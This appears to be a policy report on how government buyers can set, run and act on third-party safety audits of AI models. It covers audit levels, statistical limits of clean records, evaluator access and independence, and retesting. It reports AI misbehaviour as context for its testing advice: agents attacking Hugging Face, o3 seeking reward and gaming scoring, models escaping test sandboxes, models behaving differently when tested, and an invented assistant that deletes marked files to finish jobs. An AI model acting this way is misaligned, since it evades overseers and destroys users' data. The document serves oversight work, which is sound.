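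The next figures are also illustrative, although the audit prices are at the low end of Brundage and colleagues' estimates. Suppose AAL-1 costs $0.3 million and catches 60% of serious flaws, AAL-2 costs $1 million and catches 80%, and each missed flaw costs the buyer $10 million. Suppose also that next year's failures would all come from flaws already in the model, that a flaw costs the same however many failures it causes, and that someone either fixes each flaw the testers find or makes sure staff avoid it.

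On average, AAL-1 then saves $6 million times the chance of a failure. It pays for itself when that chance is above 5%, so all three developers should get at least AAL-1. AAL-2 costs another $0.7 million and catches another 20% of flaws, which saves another $2 million times the same chance. The extra testing is worthwhile when that chance is above 35%, so only the troubled developer gets AAL-2.

If a missed flaw costs $20 million, the threshold for AAL-2 falls to 17.5% and all three developers get that level. Doubling the loss therefore makes the developers' records irrelevant to the choice between the two levels. Losses from a flaw add up across every agency that uses the model, but one audit can serve them all, so a central buyer such as GSA has good reason to test more deeply than any single agency would.

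The newcomer falls just short of the 35% threshold, so the buyer should treat the choice between AAL-1 and AAL-2 as a tie. The audit price and expected losses total about $1.63 million with AAL-1 and $1.67 million with AAL-2. A slightly different industry average, or a b of 4 instead of 2, would change the newcomer's level to AAL-2. The troubled developer stays above the threshold and the clean developer stays below it for any b from 1 to 4. This also holds if the buyer counts the records at half weight or assumes that half of failures go unreported.

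The results are much more sensitive to the share of flaws each level catches. If AAL-2 caught 70% of flaws instead of 80%, it would be worthwhile only above a 70% chance of failure, and no developer in the example would get it. If it caught 90%, the threshold would fall to 23% and every developer would get it. Nobody has published a measurement of these percentages. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) finds that red teaming depends heavily on the testers' skill and regularly misses failures before release, so a buyer should not assume a high catch rate.

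Prices matter almost as much. At the top of Brundage and colleagues' range, AAL-1 costs $0.6 million, so moving up to a $1 million AAL-2 audit adds only $0.4 million. That lowers the threshold to 20%, and all three developers would get AAL-2. But if AAL-2 cost $2 million and AAL-1 stayed at $0.3 million, none would.

Ziosi and colleagues warn that numerical risk scores can create a false sense of precision, and these sums could easily do the same. They are better for ranking developers than for choosing an exact level. Under every set of assumptions above, a buyer that can afford one AAL-2 audit should spend it on the troubled developer's model, as long as it would use all three models for similar work. An agency that compared what its AAL-1 and AAL-2 audits caught with what later went wrong would soon have better figures for these sums than anyone has now.

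### What a clean record cannot rule out

After n independent trials without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Engineers apply the same bound to a shutdown controller's failure-free hours, and doctors and drug companies have used this "rule of three" for decades. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) credits a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand with the point that seeing no events does not mean there is no risk. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes how drug-safety staff apply the rule to side effects that never appeared in a trial.

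For the clean developer in the example, one model-year without a failure shows only that its rate is below about three failures a year, which is six times the industry average. Its expected rate of 0.33 is reassuring almost entirely because of the industry average rather than its own record.

The problem is far worse for catastrophes. If a missed flaw would cost $1 billion (the damage threshold in California's and New York's laws) and the rest of the example stayed the same, moving from AAL-1 to AAL-2 would be worthwhile whenever the annual chance of a catastrophe was above 0.35%. To show from its record alone that the chance was lower, a developer would need more than 850 model-years without a catastrophe, which is far more than any developer has.

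Minor failures are more common than major ones, but they help estimate the risk of major ones only if both share a cause. A company that ignores alerts about small problems may well ignore an alert about a large one. But a chatbot's rate of rude answers is almost useless for predicting whether it could help someone make a pathogen, because that depends on different knowledge and guardrails. Ziosi and colleagues note that historical data are sparse or missing for unlikely but severe risks, and that loss of control has no relevant history at all. Experts can estimate these risks instead, but researchers know little about how reliable such estimates are for AI.

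Test results have the same weakness as records. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates the highest rate of harmful answers consistent with a clean result on several widely used sets of test prompts. If a model gives no harmful answers to 520 prompts, the result shows that its rate is below 0.57%. With 2,100 prompts, the limit falls to 0.14%. A model that gave a harmful answer to one prompt in a thousand would still give none on the 520-prompt set 59% of the time.

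Those figures assume that each prompt is a separate trial, but test writers often produce many prompts from one template. Kaur estimates that with 25 prompts per template and modest similarity between the answers, a set is equivalent to only about 29% as many separate prompts. The 520 prompts would then count as about 150, and the upper limit on the failure rate would be around 2%.

When a study reports no side effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they followed, and for how long. These are also good questions to ask a developer that says its last model caused no incidents.

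Clean results give even less assurance about an agent that can keep trying. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers an agent that must pass four stages to complete a dangerous task. Testers give the agent ten tries at each stage, and it fails every time. The researchers calculate how many attempts the agent could make in real use before the testers could no longer be 97.5% confident that its chance of completing the task was at most 1%. The answer is at least 169 attempts if every failure sends the agent back to the start, but only 10 if it keeps its progress.

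The OpenAI agents that shared a message board before the Hugging Face attack probably kept most of their progress between attempts, so ten clean tests of each stage would have provided very little assurance about them. The calculation also assumes that the agent is no better at each stage in real use than it was in the test, which the test cannot confirm.

### A testing floor

A good safety record cannot rule out rare disasters, so a buyer needs to set a minimum amount of testing for each model, whatever its developer's record. The buyer should base this minimum on the model's abilities and the work it will do, and use the record only to decide how much testing to add.

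Under Kaur's method, a good record would save little testing anyway. The strength of evidence a regulator needs depends on how much worse it is to release an unsafe model than to delay a safe one, and on the odds that the model is unsafe before testing. Suppose the regulator thinks an unsafe release is 100 times worse than a delay, and starts from even odds. To accept that a model's rate of harmful answers is 0.5% rather than 1%, it needs to test 915 prompts and get no harmful answers. If both rates are ten times lower, it needs 9,204 prompts, and if they are a hundred times lower, 92,097.

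The developer's record affects only the starting odds. If an excellent record halved the odds that the model was unsafe, the same formula would require 777 prompts instead of 915, or 15% fewer. The rarity of the harm matters far more. Kaur concludes that, for the rarest harms, no affordable set of prompts is large enough and regulators should ask for other kinds of evidence instead of larger tests.

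Brundage and colleagues' recommendations are a reasonable minimum for models of different abilities, with AAL-1 for frontier models in general and AAL-2 for those of the most advanced companies once enough auditors can do it. According to Charnock and colleagues, the Illinois law SB 315 requires large frontier developers, whatever their history, to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the law. That audit doesn't test each model, so a buyer still needs its own minimum for testing.

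The minimum level of testing can rise or fall with the stakes. An agency that gives a model access to its payments system, or lets it operate other software unsupervised, has reason to insist on AAL-2 even from a developer it trusts. But suppose a small office wants an older model to sort its letters, and a missed flaw would cost at most $100,000. With a 60% catch rate, AAL-1 would save at most $60,000, so it could never pay for itself. The office would do better to read someone else's audit and spend a few days trying the model on its own letters.

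A testing floor has to apply to each serious risk separately. Ziosi and colleagues point out that nobody has settled how to add up a model's different risks, or whether one unacceptable risk should make the whole model unacceptable. Until someone does, a buyer should not let a developer's excellent record on privacy make up for missing tests on biological weapons. Ziosi and colleagues also note that in aviation the FAA, not the manufacturer, decides what rate of catastrophic accidents is acceptable. Likewise, a developer should not set the testing floor for its own models.

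If every model must get a substantial minimum of testing, careful developers pay to test for risks they may have already dealt with, and testers have less time for careless developers. This is a fair objection to a high minimum for ordinary uses, but it is much weaker for the most capable models, because few companies make them and a single missed catastrophe would cost more than thousands of audits.

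### What should raise or lower the level

The troubled developer's four failures could mean very different things depending on what caused them and what the company did next, so a buyer can adjust how much each one counts.

The most worrying failures are those that recur. Charnock and colleagues give the example of OpenAI's o3 model, released in 2025, which became more inclined to seek reward as training went on. They link this to the Hugging Face agents' interest in how their test was scored, and infer that OpenAI had not fully fixed the tendency. The two cases might have separate causes, but they are similar enough that a buyer should test every new OpenAI model for this behaviour and give the o3 evidence full weight despite its age.

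Concealment makes even the good parts of a record less useful. If the buyer believes that the clean developer reports only a tenth of its failures, the estimated chance of a failure next year rises from 25% to 32%, almost the same as for a company with no record at all. Any hidden failure that comes to light also counts as a failure. Brundage and colleagues similarly propose that auditors draw an adverse inference when a company refuses access without justification, as financial auditors do, and that the company be able to take the dispute to arbitration.

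A repair should lower the level only after someone independent has checked it on the model that the buyer will use. If an evaluator confirms that the developer has removed the cause of three of the four failures, the buyer can drop those three from the count. The chance of a failure then falls from 60% to 31%, and AAL-1 is enough. With only two confirmed repairs, the chance is 42% and AAL-2 still applies. Developers therefore have a strong reason to give evaluators access. Charnock and colleagues add that a fix can stop working when a company changes its systems, which is one reason they prefer evaluators who stay to those who visit once. xAI's disputed repair of its image tools shows the risk of relying on a developer's announcement.

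Old failures should gradually count for less, so that a developer can recover from them. Without any discount for age, the troubled developer would need about six more model-years without a failure to get back below the 35% threshold, though it would get there sooner with several models in use at once. Half weight for the previous generation is a reasonable starting point, but only a convention. The discount should be smaller for a modest update from the same team and larger for a new model from a reorganised company.

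A failure should also count most towards tests for the same type of risk. Grok's sexual images were a strong reason to test any xAI image tool, but only a weak reason to spend another month checking how well Grok summarises contracts. The buyer can calculate the amount of testing separately for each type of risk, although each calculation will then use fewer failures and depend more on the industry average. Management failures are an exception. The alerts OpenAI's staff missed before the Hugging Face attack are relevant to every risk its monitoring is supposed to catch.

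A buyer can sometimes add testing without moving from AAL-1 to AAL-2. Charnock and colleagues recommend that each review be proportionate to what prompted it, so a serious incident might lead to a narrow investigation of that incident and the safeguards that failed. Suppose a targeted test costs $100,000 and catches another 10% of flaws. If a missed flaw costs $10 million, the test pays for itself when the chance of failure is above 10%, so it would be worth adding to AAL-1 for both the clean developer and the newcomer. The buyer should also leave slack in the schedule, because METR and Redwood Research planned to spend two days at OpenAI and needed six.

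The buyer should decide how much each of these things counts before it looks at any particular company, which leaves less room for favouritism.

### Newcomers

The method gives a newcomer the industry average, which seems about right because the newcomer is neither credited with a clean record it hasn't earned nor blamed for other companies' failures. In the example, its expected rate is higher than the clean developer's and half the troubled developer's. The estimate changes quickly as the newcomer builds a record. After one model-year without a failure, it has the same expected rate as the clean developer, 0.33. After one model-year with a single failure, its chance of another in the next year is 44%, which is enough to move it to AAL-2.

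Newcomers might be worse than average, because they have less experience and fewer safety staff, or better, if they make simpler products for a narrow purpose. Nobody has the data to tell which. A buyer who suspects that newcomers vary more than established companies can choose a smaller b for them, so that their early results count for more in either direction. Raising their assumed failure rate without evidence would be unfair and would favor established developers.

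The same testing requirement can burden a small developer more than a large one. A $300,000 audit would hardly matter to the largest developers, but it could use up much of a startup's budget. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that small startups unable to undergo even a low-level audit might decide not to launch a product. Their definition of frontier AI helps a little, because it excludes startups whose models are more than a year behind the best. They also mention letting technically knowledgeable regulators grant quick exemptions, though they note that every way of adjusting thresholds has problems.

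Buyers can also help new developers without lowering the minimum amount of testing. They can pay for the audit themselves, which makes the auditor less dependent on the company it is examining. They can accept an audit commissioned by another buyer if it covers the same version of the model and similar work, so that a startup does not need a separate audit for every customer. They can also start with a small trial on low-stakes work and keep careful logs. A few months of these first-hand logs would give the newcomer a better record than most established developers have.

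Buyers should also check that a newcomer is really new. A startup that adapts another company's model inherits at least some of that model's weaknesses, so the original developer's record is relevant even if the startup has none. An earlier record is also relevant when a company changes its name, or when a team leaves one developer to found another and brings its methods with it.

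## How should the testing itself be run?

Suppose an agency wants an AI assistant to file documents, sort mail and manage calendars, and has decided how deeply to test it. The agency still has to choose the tests, get the access they require, run them fairly and decide what to do about the results.

### Common tests and tests from the record

The agency is comparing three suppliers, so some tests should be the same for all three. These tests cover the assistant's ordinary work and the serious risks in the testing floor. Testers might measure how often each model misfiles a document, how often it helps with a dangerous request, and whether it obeys an instruction a stranger has hidden in an incoming email. They might also give each model a job it cannot finish within its permissions and see whether it stops.

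The other tests are based on each developer's history. For example, OpenAI's models would get extra tests for attempts to fool the scoring, and xAI's would get more tests for compliance with requests they should refuse.

Testers should not combine the results of the common tests and the tests based on a developer's record into one score. More testing finds more faults, so a developer with a bad record would probably score worse even if its new model was no worse than the others. Only the common tests allow a fair comparison between developers, while the tests based on the record check whether a known problem has gone away.

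Shared tests are currently hard to find. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that, without technical standards, assessors design their work inconsistently, which makes their results difficult to compare. But one evaluator can take several developers through the same process. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR non-public information for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly have started small unauthorised operations, but could not have made them hard to shut down. It tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026.

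The agency should keep its common tests private, because a developer could train its next model on published ones. It should replace some of them each year but leave the others unchanged so it can compare new models with old ones.

### Turning a past failure into a test

In this invented case, staff asked the supplier's previous model to free some space in a shared folder, and it deleted several files whose names ended in "KEEP". The supplier blamed the software that connected the model to the folder. The software cut off long file names, so "KEEP" never reached the model. The supplier says it has repaired the software.

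Testers first try to reproduce the failure with the old model and the old software. If they can't, a clean result from the new model will mean little, because the test itself may be faulty. They then give the new model the same job, followed by similar jobs with different folders, instructions and ways of marking a file. To check the supplier's explanation, they run the old model on the repaired software, changing only the software. Finally, they look for the same fault in mail and calendars, where nobody has reported it.

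| Test | Model | Software | Runs | Runs with marked items deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original job | Old | Old | 50 | 15 (30%) |
| Original job | New | Repaired | 50 | 0 |
| Varied jobs | New | Repaired | 200 | 12 (6%) |
| Original job, to check the cause | Old | Repaired | 50 | 13 (26%) |
| Mail and calendar jobs | New | Repaired | 200 | 22 (11%) |

The new model passed the original test, but 50 runs without a failure cannot rule out a failure rate of up to about 6%, and the model failed at about that rate on the varied jobs. This pattern could easily occur if the supplier had trained the new model on the original incident.

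The supplier's explanation also looks wrong. When the old model could see the full names, it still deleted marked files nearly as often as before, and the small difference could be chance. It would have almost stopped if the shortened names had been the whole cause. More likely, the model ignores markings when it is trying to finish a job. The mail and calendar results fit this explanation, because the software in those tests never shortened anything.

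The supplier may have believed what it said. Anthropic's researchers overturned the company's own first account of its models' break-ins with a similar experiment.

If the supplier has retired the old model, testers can check the test on another model known to make the same mistake. They should use copies of files and invented mailboxes, and confirm for themselves that the test system has no route to the internet. The four developers whose models broke out of Irregular's exercises had relied on someone else to ensure this.

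### Access and time

Appendix 3.4 of the safety chapter in the European Commission's code of practice sets a useful standard for what testers need. They should have enough time to design, debug, run and analyse their tests, and at least 20 business days is appropriate for most risks and methods. Where the work calls for it, they should also get the model's written reasoning, its system prompt, past test results and the version with the fewest guardrails. They should also have enough computing power for long and repeated runs, and engineering help to find bugs or refusals that make the model look less capable than it is. These terms apply to developers who signed the code, but any large buyer could copy them into a contract.

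Many outside testers have had much less time. The blogger miclchen used an AI model to collect published figures up to April 2026 for *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, and checked some of the model's work. The Future of Life Institute compared developers in late 2025, relying partly on the developers' own survey answers. The figures for Gemini and Grok come from that survey and are the longest access any outside tester had.

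| Model | Outside tester | Time before release |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | METR | 3 weeks |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | SecureBio, which tests for biological risks | 8 days |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | Not named | 3 to 5 weeks |
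| Grok 4 (2025) | Not named | More than 5 weeks |

Only xAI's figure clearly meets the 20-day standard, though Google's may. Neither company named its testers, so a buyer cannot ask the testers what they did or found. xAI reported the longest access but had one of the worst public records on safety of any developer, so a long access period alone shouldn't reassure anyone. The table may also be unrepresentative, because developers often publish no figure.

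Very short access can prevent a test from happening. Apollo Research, which looks for signs that models are secretly working against their developers, got one version of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and a second on 26 January. The model came out on 5 February. Apollo gave no formal assessment because it expected the necessary experiments to take significant time to develop.

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) explains that testers with only one to three weeks can use existing tools to find obvious weaknesses, but usually cannot design new tests, adapt old ones or repeat those that went wrong. This is a particular problem for tests based on a developer's safety record, because someone has to write most of them from scratch.

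More time also has limited value if testers can only type questions and read answers. If they can see the probabilities behind each word, or train the model further on their own data, they can estimate its abilities more accurately and find behaviour that questions alone would miss. Full access to the model's internal workings allows even deeper testing. Charnock and colleagues suggest the shallowest access for minor updates and deeper access for large jumps in ability. For the office assistant, questions and realistic tasks would probably be enough, and evaluators who test the model for everyone could do the deeper work.

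Unlike evaluators who test models before release, the agency can take four weeks without holding up anyone else if the model is already on sale.

### With guardrails, without them, and as staff will use it

Testing a model without guardrails helps the agency estimate how much harm it could do if someone got past them, and testing it with guardrails helps estimate how difficult getting past them would be. A good result on one test can hide a bad result on the other.

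Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, using models that are now old. They had no access to versions without guardrails, so they measured chemistry knowledge with questions harmless enough to avoid refusals. They then rewrote the questions as requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both answered 70–75% of the harmless questions correctly, but GPT-4o complied with about half of the dangerous requests and o1 with fewer than 15%. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro also complied with fewer than 15%, but it answered only 45% of the harmless questions correctly.

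A buyer who tested only knowledge would have considered GPT-4o and o1 equally risky, and one who tested only refusals would have considered o1 and Gemini equally safe, although o1 could have done more damage if its guardrails had failed.

Most buyers will not get a version without guardrails, and giving one to every customer would be dangerous. They can ask for an independent evaluator's results or use the same workaround as Bowen and colleagues. Evaluators get different levels of access depending on the developer. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI, xAI and Z.ai had given outside testers a model without safety training, while Google had only switched off the filters around Gemini. Results from these two types of access are not directly comparable, because a model with safety training can still refuse a request when its filters are off.

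The agency also has to test the assistant exactly as staff will use it, with the same system prompt, filters, tools and permissions. A chatbot that ignores the word "KEEP" is a nuisance, but an assistant with permission to delete files can destroy records by making the same mistake. The agency's own restrictions can also remove a risk, so testing without them could lead it to needlessly reject a model over a fault that staff could never trigger.

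### Making the comparison fair

Elicitation means drawing out the most a model can do, for example by giving it more time to reason, better tools or extra training. A tester who makes only a brief attempt at this won't learn much about what a determined criminal could get the model to do. Under the EU code, testers should at least match the skill of the people who might misuse the model and the conditions in which customers will use it.

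Testers should put the same effort into each developer's model, measured in staff hours, attempts and computing power. Giving every model identical prompts is not quite enough, because models can be surprisingly sensitive to small changes in a prompt, and settings such as temperature, which controls how random the answers are, can affect results, as the Frontier Model Forum notes. If testers wrote their prompts while practising on one developer's model, that model may have an unfair advantage or disadvantage. They can run the same prompts on every model first, then spend equal hours trying to draw stronger performance from each one, and report both results.

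The agency also needs enough runs to tell the models apart. If a model fails 10 times in 100 independent runs, its true failure rate is probably between about 6% and 17%. With 40 failures in 400 runs, the range narrows to between 7% and 13%. If one supplier's model fails 10 of 100 runs and another's fails 13 of 100, the agency should treat the two as equal.

Running one task 400 times would measure performance on that task precisely but provide almost no information about the rest of the job. Running forty tasks ten times each would usually be better. Runs of the same task tend to have similar results, though, so the true range would be somewhat wider than the figures above.

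Graders should not know which developer's model produced the answers. Someone must also read a sample of the full transcripts, because scores can be badly misleading. For example, a model that deleted no files because the delete button was broken would get a perfect score on the "KEEP" test. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, so a clean result is weaker evidence than it would seem from the number of runs.

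### Choosing and paying the evaluator

Developers usually choose who examines them. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that experts were concerned about this practice at Anthropic and OpenAI. An agency that is paying for the tests can choose the evaluator itself and let the developer object only over security or a conflict of interest. Small buyers could share the cost and choose an evaluator together.

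In September 2026, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, an open letter about evaluators who work inside developers. The signatories want evaluators that no developer owns or governs, that do no other significant business with developers, and whose payment never depends on their findings. Brundage and colleagues would add compulsory disclosure of financial ties, standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and a waiting period for people who move between auditing and the industry.

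Existing arrangements meet these conditions to varying degrees. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) announced assessments by four organisations. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, takes no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI covers its computing costs and must approve the staff Transluce sends. Goodfire studies the inner workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work, and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion. Goodfire's work may well make the models safer, but a buyer should not treat it as an independent test.

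Google's arrangement in 2025 had a different weakness. Outside groups chose their own methods, but Google's staff rated the severity of the groups' findings and wrote the reports. An outside group could therefore find a serious problem and have no say in whether Google reported it as serious.

### The right to publish

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI soon endorsed "editorial independence". But in October two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators published.

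OpenAI's terms for evaluators have improved since 2025, when they needed its approval to publish and it treated the output of unreleased models as confidential. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project, starting in early December 2026, in which Transluce has editorial control of its report. OpenAI can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information, but Transluce can say publicly if doing so meaningfully affected its conclusions.

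Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a larger project, with six people working inside OpenAI for four months. Under the terms that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI cannot ask Apollo to cut a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. This is a sensible compromise, because readers at least learn that something is missing.

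Another restriction, which is harder to defend, bars Transluce from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full findings. The attack on Hugging Face came mainly from such a model. A buyer reading Transluce's public report would learn nothing about these models, even if a failure by one raised doubts about how OpenAI monitors all its models.

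NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many researchers think the programme falls far short of what OpenAI promised. Chief executive Sam Altman had said outsiders would get "employee level" access, but Transluce says its access is not comparable. The projects are still a clear improvement on a few days with an unreleased model.

The agency should make sure it gets the complete report on its assistant, regardless of how much is made public. It should publish at least the tests, the number of runs, the main results, any access the developer refused and the effect of any cuts. The developer should have a short, fixed period to correct factual errors in the draft, but no power to change the conclusions.

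### Secrecy, security and delay

Developers have reasons to limit access. Evaluators who work inside several companies could carry trade secrets from one to another, even unintentionally. Someone could steal a model version that lacks guardrails and use it for an attack. Supervising evaluators also takes time from staff who may already be busy with a release.

Reuters reported that the safeguards under discussion include having the developer's employees watch evaluators at work and barring evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. Both could protect secrets, but the developer's staff may speak less freely with a colleague watching, and a strict ban would make models harder to compare because the same people could not test rival models in the same month. An evaluation organization could solve the second problem by having one team run the common tests on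 every model from outside while a different team works inside each company.

Charnock and colleagues suggest less intrusive protections. A developer can keep a model on its own servers and let evaluators study it through a controlled connection. It can log every file they open, give them accounts that expire automatically, and show them the most sensitive documents only in a secure room. RUSI (2026), a British defence and security think tank, has drawn up a matrix of the risks of different types of access, which could help a buyer avoid demanding more access than a test needs.

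The Frontier Model Forum thinks evaluators should get only the information they need. That is a reasonable starting point, but evaluators often don't know what they need until they find something odd. Transluce can ask for more access during its project, and it will report what it requested and what OpenAI declined. Any buyer of testing could include the same term.

Evaluators also need to keep their tests secret, because a developer that keeps copies can train its next model to pass them. Under the EU code, developers may not store or analyse evaluators' test runs without permission. Anthropic, Google, xAI and Z.ai have said, either to the Future of Life Institute or elsewhere, that they do not keep this data. OpenAI offers the same protection on request when technically feasible. Buyers have little means of checking these claims, which is another reason to replace some tests every year.

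*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. A delay is sensible when publication would help attackers, as long as it has a fixed limit. The agency should hear about the problem immediately, because it has to decide whether staff can keep using the assistant.

Twenty business days is a long wait for a developer that releases a model every couple of months, and the model may change during that time. Evaluators can start with a nearly finished version and repeat the most important tests on the final one. Delay is usually less of a problem for the agency, because its staff can keep using the assistant they already have.

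### When a developer refuses access

*OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported in September that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic would give the UK AI Security Institute access to its new models. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

A developer's refusal to give testers access to a model is some evidence of a problem, but the strength of that evidence depends on why developers refuse. Suppose 30% of new models have a serious flaw, and developers refuse access to half of the flawed models and a quarter of the sound ones. A model that the developer withholds then has a 46% chance of being flawed. If developers refused access to sound models as often as to flawed ones, perhaps because of politics or a tight schedule, the chance would stay at 30%.

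The more certain consequence of a refusal is that nobody has done the test. The agency should ask for the reason in writing and offer an alternative, such as a different evaluator or a test at the developer's offices. If the developer accepts, the agency has lost little. If it refuses every reasonable offer, the agency should draw an adverse inference, as Brundage and colleagues propose, and shouldn't use the model for anything that depends on the missing test. For example, if a supplier won't allow the hidden-instruction test, the agency shouldn't connect that supplier's assistant to agency mail.

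Giving testers far too little time should count as a partial refusal, and so should capping their questions so low that they can't do enough runs. In the 2025 survey, Google and xAI said they capped evaluators' use at higher limits than ordinary customers get, while Z.ai reported no limits.

The Future of Life Institute found no mention of outside testing before release for the Meta, DeepSeek or Alibaba models it examined. Anyone can download Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1, so a buyer can test them without the developer's permission. Alibaba did not release Qwen3-Max for download, so a buyer would need Alibaba's cooperation to run any tests that an ordinary customer couldn't.

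### The decision

The agency should decide what counts as a pass before it sees any results. Otherwise, officials who want the assistant can easily persuade themselves that an 11% failure rate is acceptable. For example, the agency might have required that the office assistant delete marked items less than 1% of the time. The new model, at 11%, would fail.

The agency could approve the assistant on the condition that it can't delete anything and can move items only to a folder from which staff can recover them. Testers would then repeat the varied jobs to check that the restriction works and that the model doesn't find another way to get rid of files. This is probably the best choice, because the fault is easy to contain and the assistant may be useful for everything else.

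Deferring the decision would make more sense if the supplier expected to have a repaired version within weeks, or if an important test was still missing. A deferral needs an end date and a list of what the supplier must provide, so that it does not become an approval by default.

The agency should refuse the model if the fault is serious and no practical restriction would contain it. For instance, if the assistant regularly obeyed hidden instructions to send confidential mail to strangers, the agency should not let it read incoming mail. The refusal should cover only this version and this use, since the same model might still be suitable for drafting newsletters.

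Only models that pass every essential test in the configuration staff will use should get unconditional approval. That approval should still expire after a set period or when something important changes.

An official who approves a model despite a failed test should have to sign a written explanation. The Pentagon's reviewers warned their superiors about Grok, but as far as outsiders know, nobody had to respond to the warnings.

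### When to test again

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) retests models after significant updates and after outside developments that give users new ways to draw out a model's abilities. Brundage and colleagues also recommend a review after a serious incident. The agency does not have to repeat every test each time.

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| A new version of the model | The common tests and all tests from the developer's record |
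| A new tool, or wider permissions | Tests of the assistant as staff will use it, especially with hidden instructions |
| A new system prompt or filter | Guardrail tests and a sample of ordinary work |
| Further training for a specialist field | Guardrail tests and tests of dangerous abilities in that field |
| The ability to handle much longer documents | Guardrail tests and ordinary work with long documents |
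| A newly published way around guardrails | Guardrail tests using that method |
| A serious incident involving any of the developer's models | A new test based on the incident |

The agency may not hear about every change. GSA's seven-day notice requirement, for instance, covers only changes that make a model materially worse. The agency can run a small, fixed set of tests automatically every week to help detect changes itself. If the assistant's results suddenly shift, someone should find out why before staff rely on it further, even if the supplier says nothing has changed.

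### Adding the results to the record

The agency should add its results to the developer's record in a form the next buyer can use. Each entry should include the exact model version, the date, the software the model ran in, the permissions it had, the number of runs and the access testers had. The agency should record clean results as well as failures. Otherwise, the developers whose models are tested most would build up the longest lists of faults.

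The new model deleted marked items in 34 runs, but these should count as one unrepaired cause rather than 34 failures. The record should list them as a guardrail failure if the supplier had measures to protect marked files, and otherwise as an ordinary fault. They are not an incident, because nobody lost a real file. The original deletion of the agency's files was an incident if it caused actual harm, and it should stay in the record with a note that the supplier's first explanation failed a test.

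The supplier should be able to attach a reply, and if a later version passes both the original job and the varied ones, the agency should record the repair as prominently as the failure. The agency should also move the "KEEP" test into next year's common set, because the other two suppliers may have had the same problem without anyone checking.
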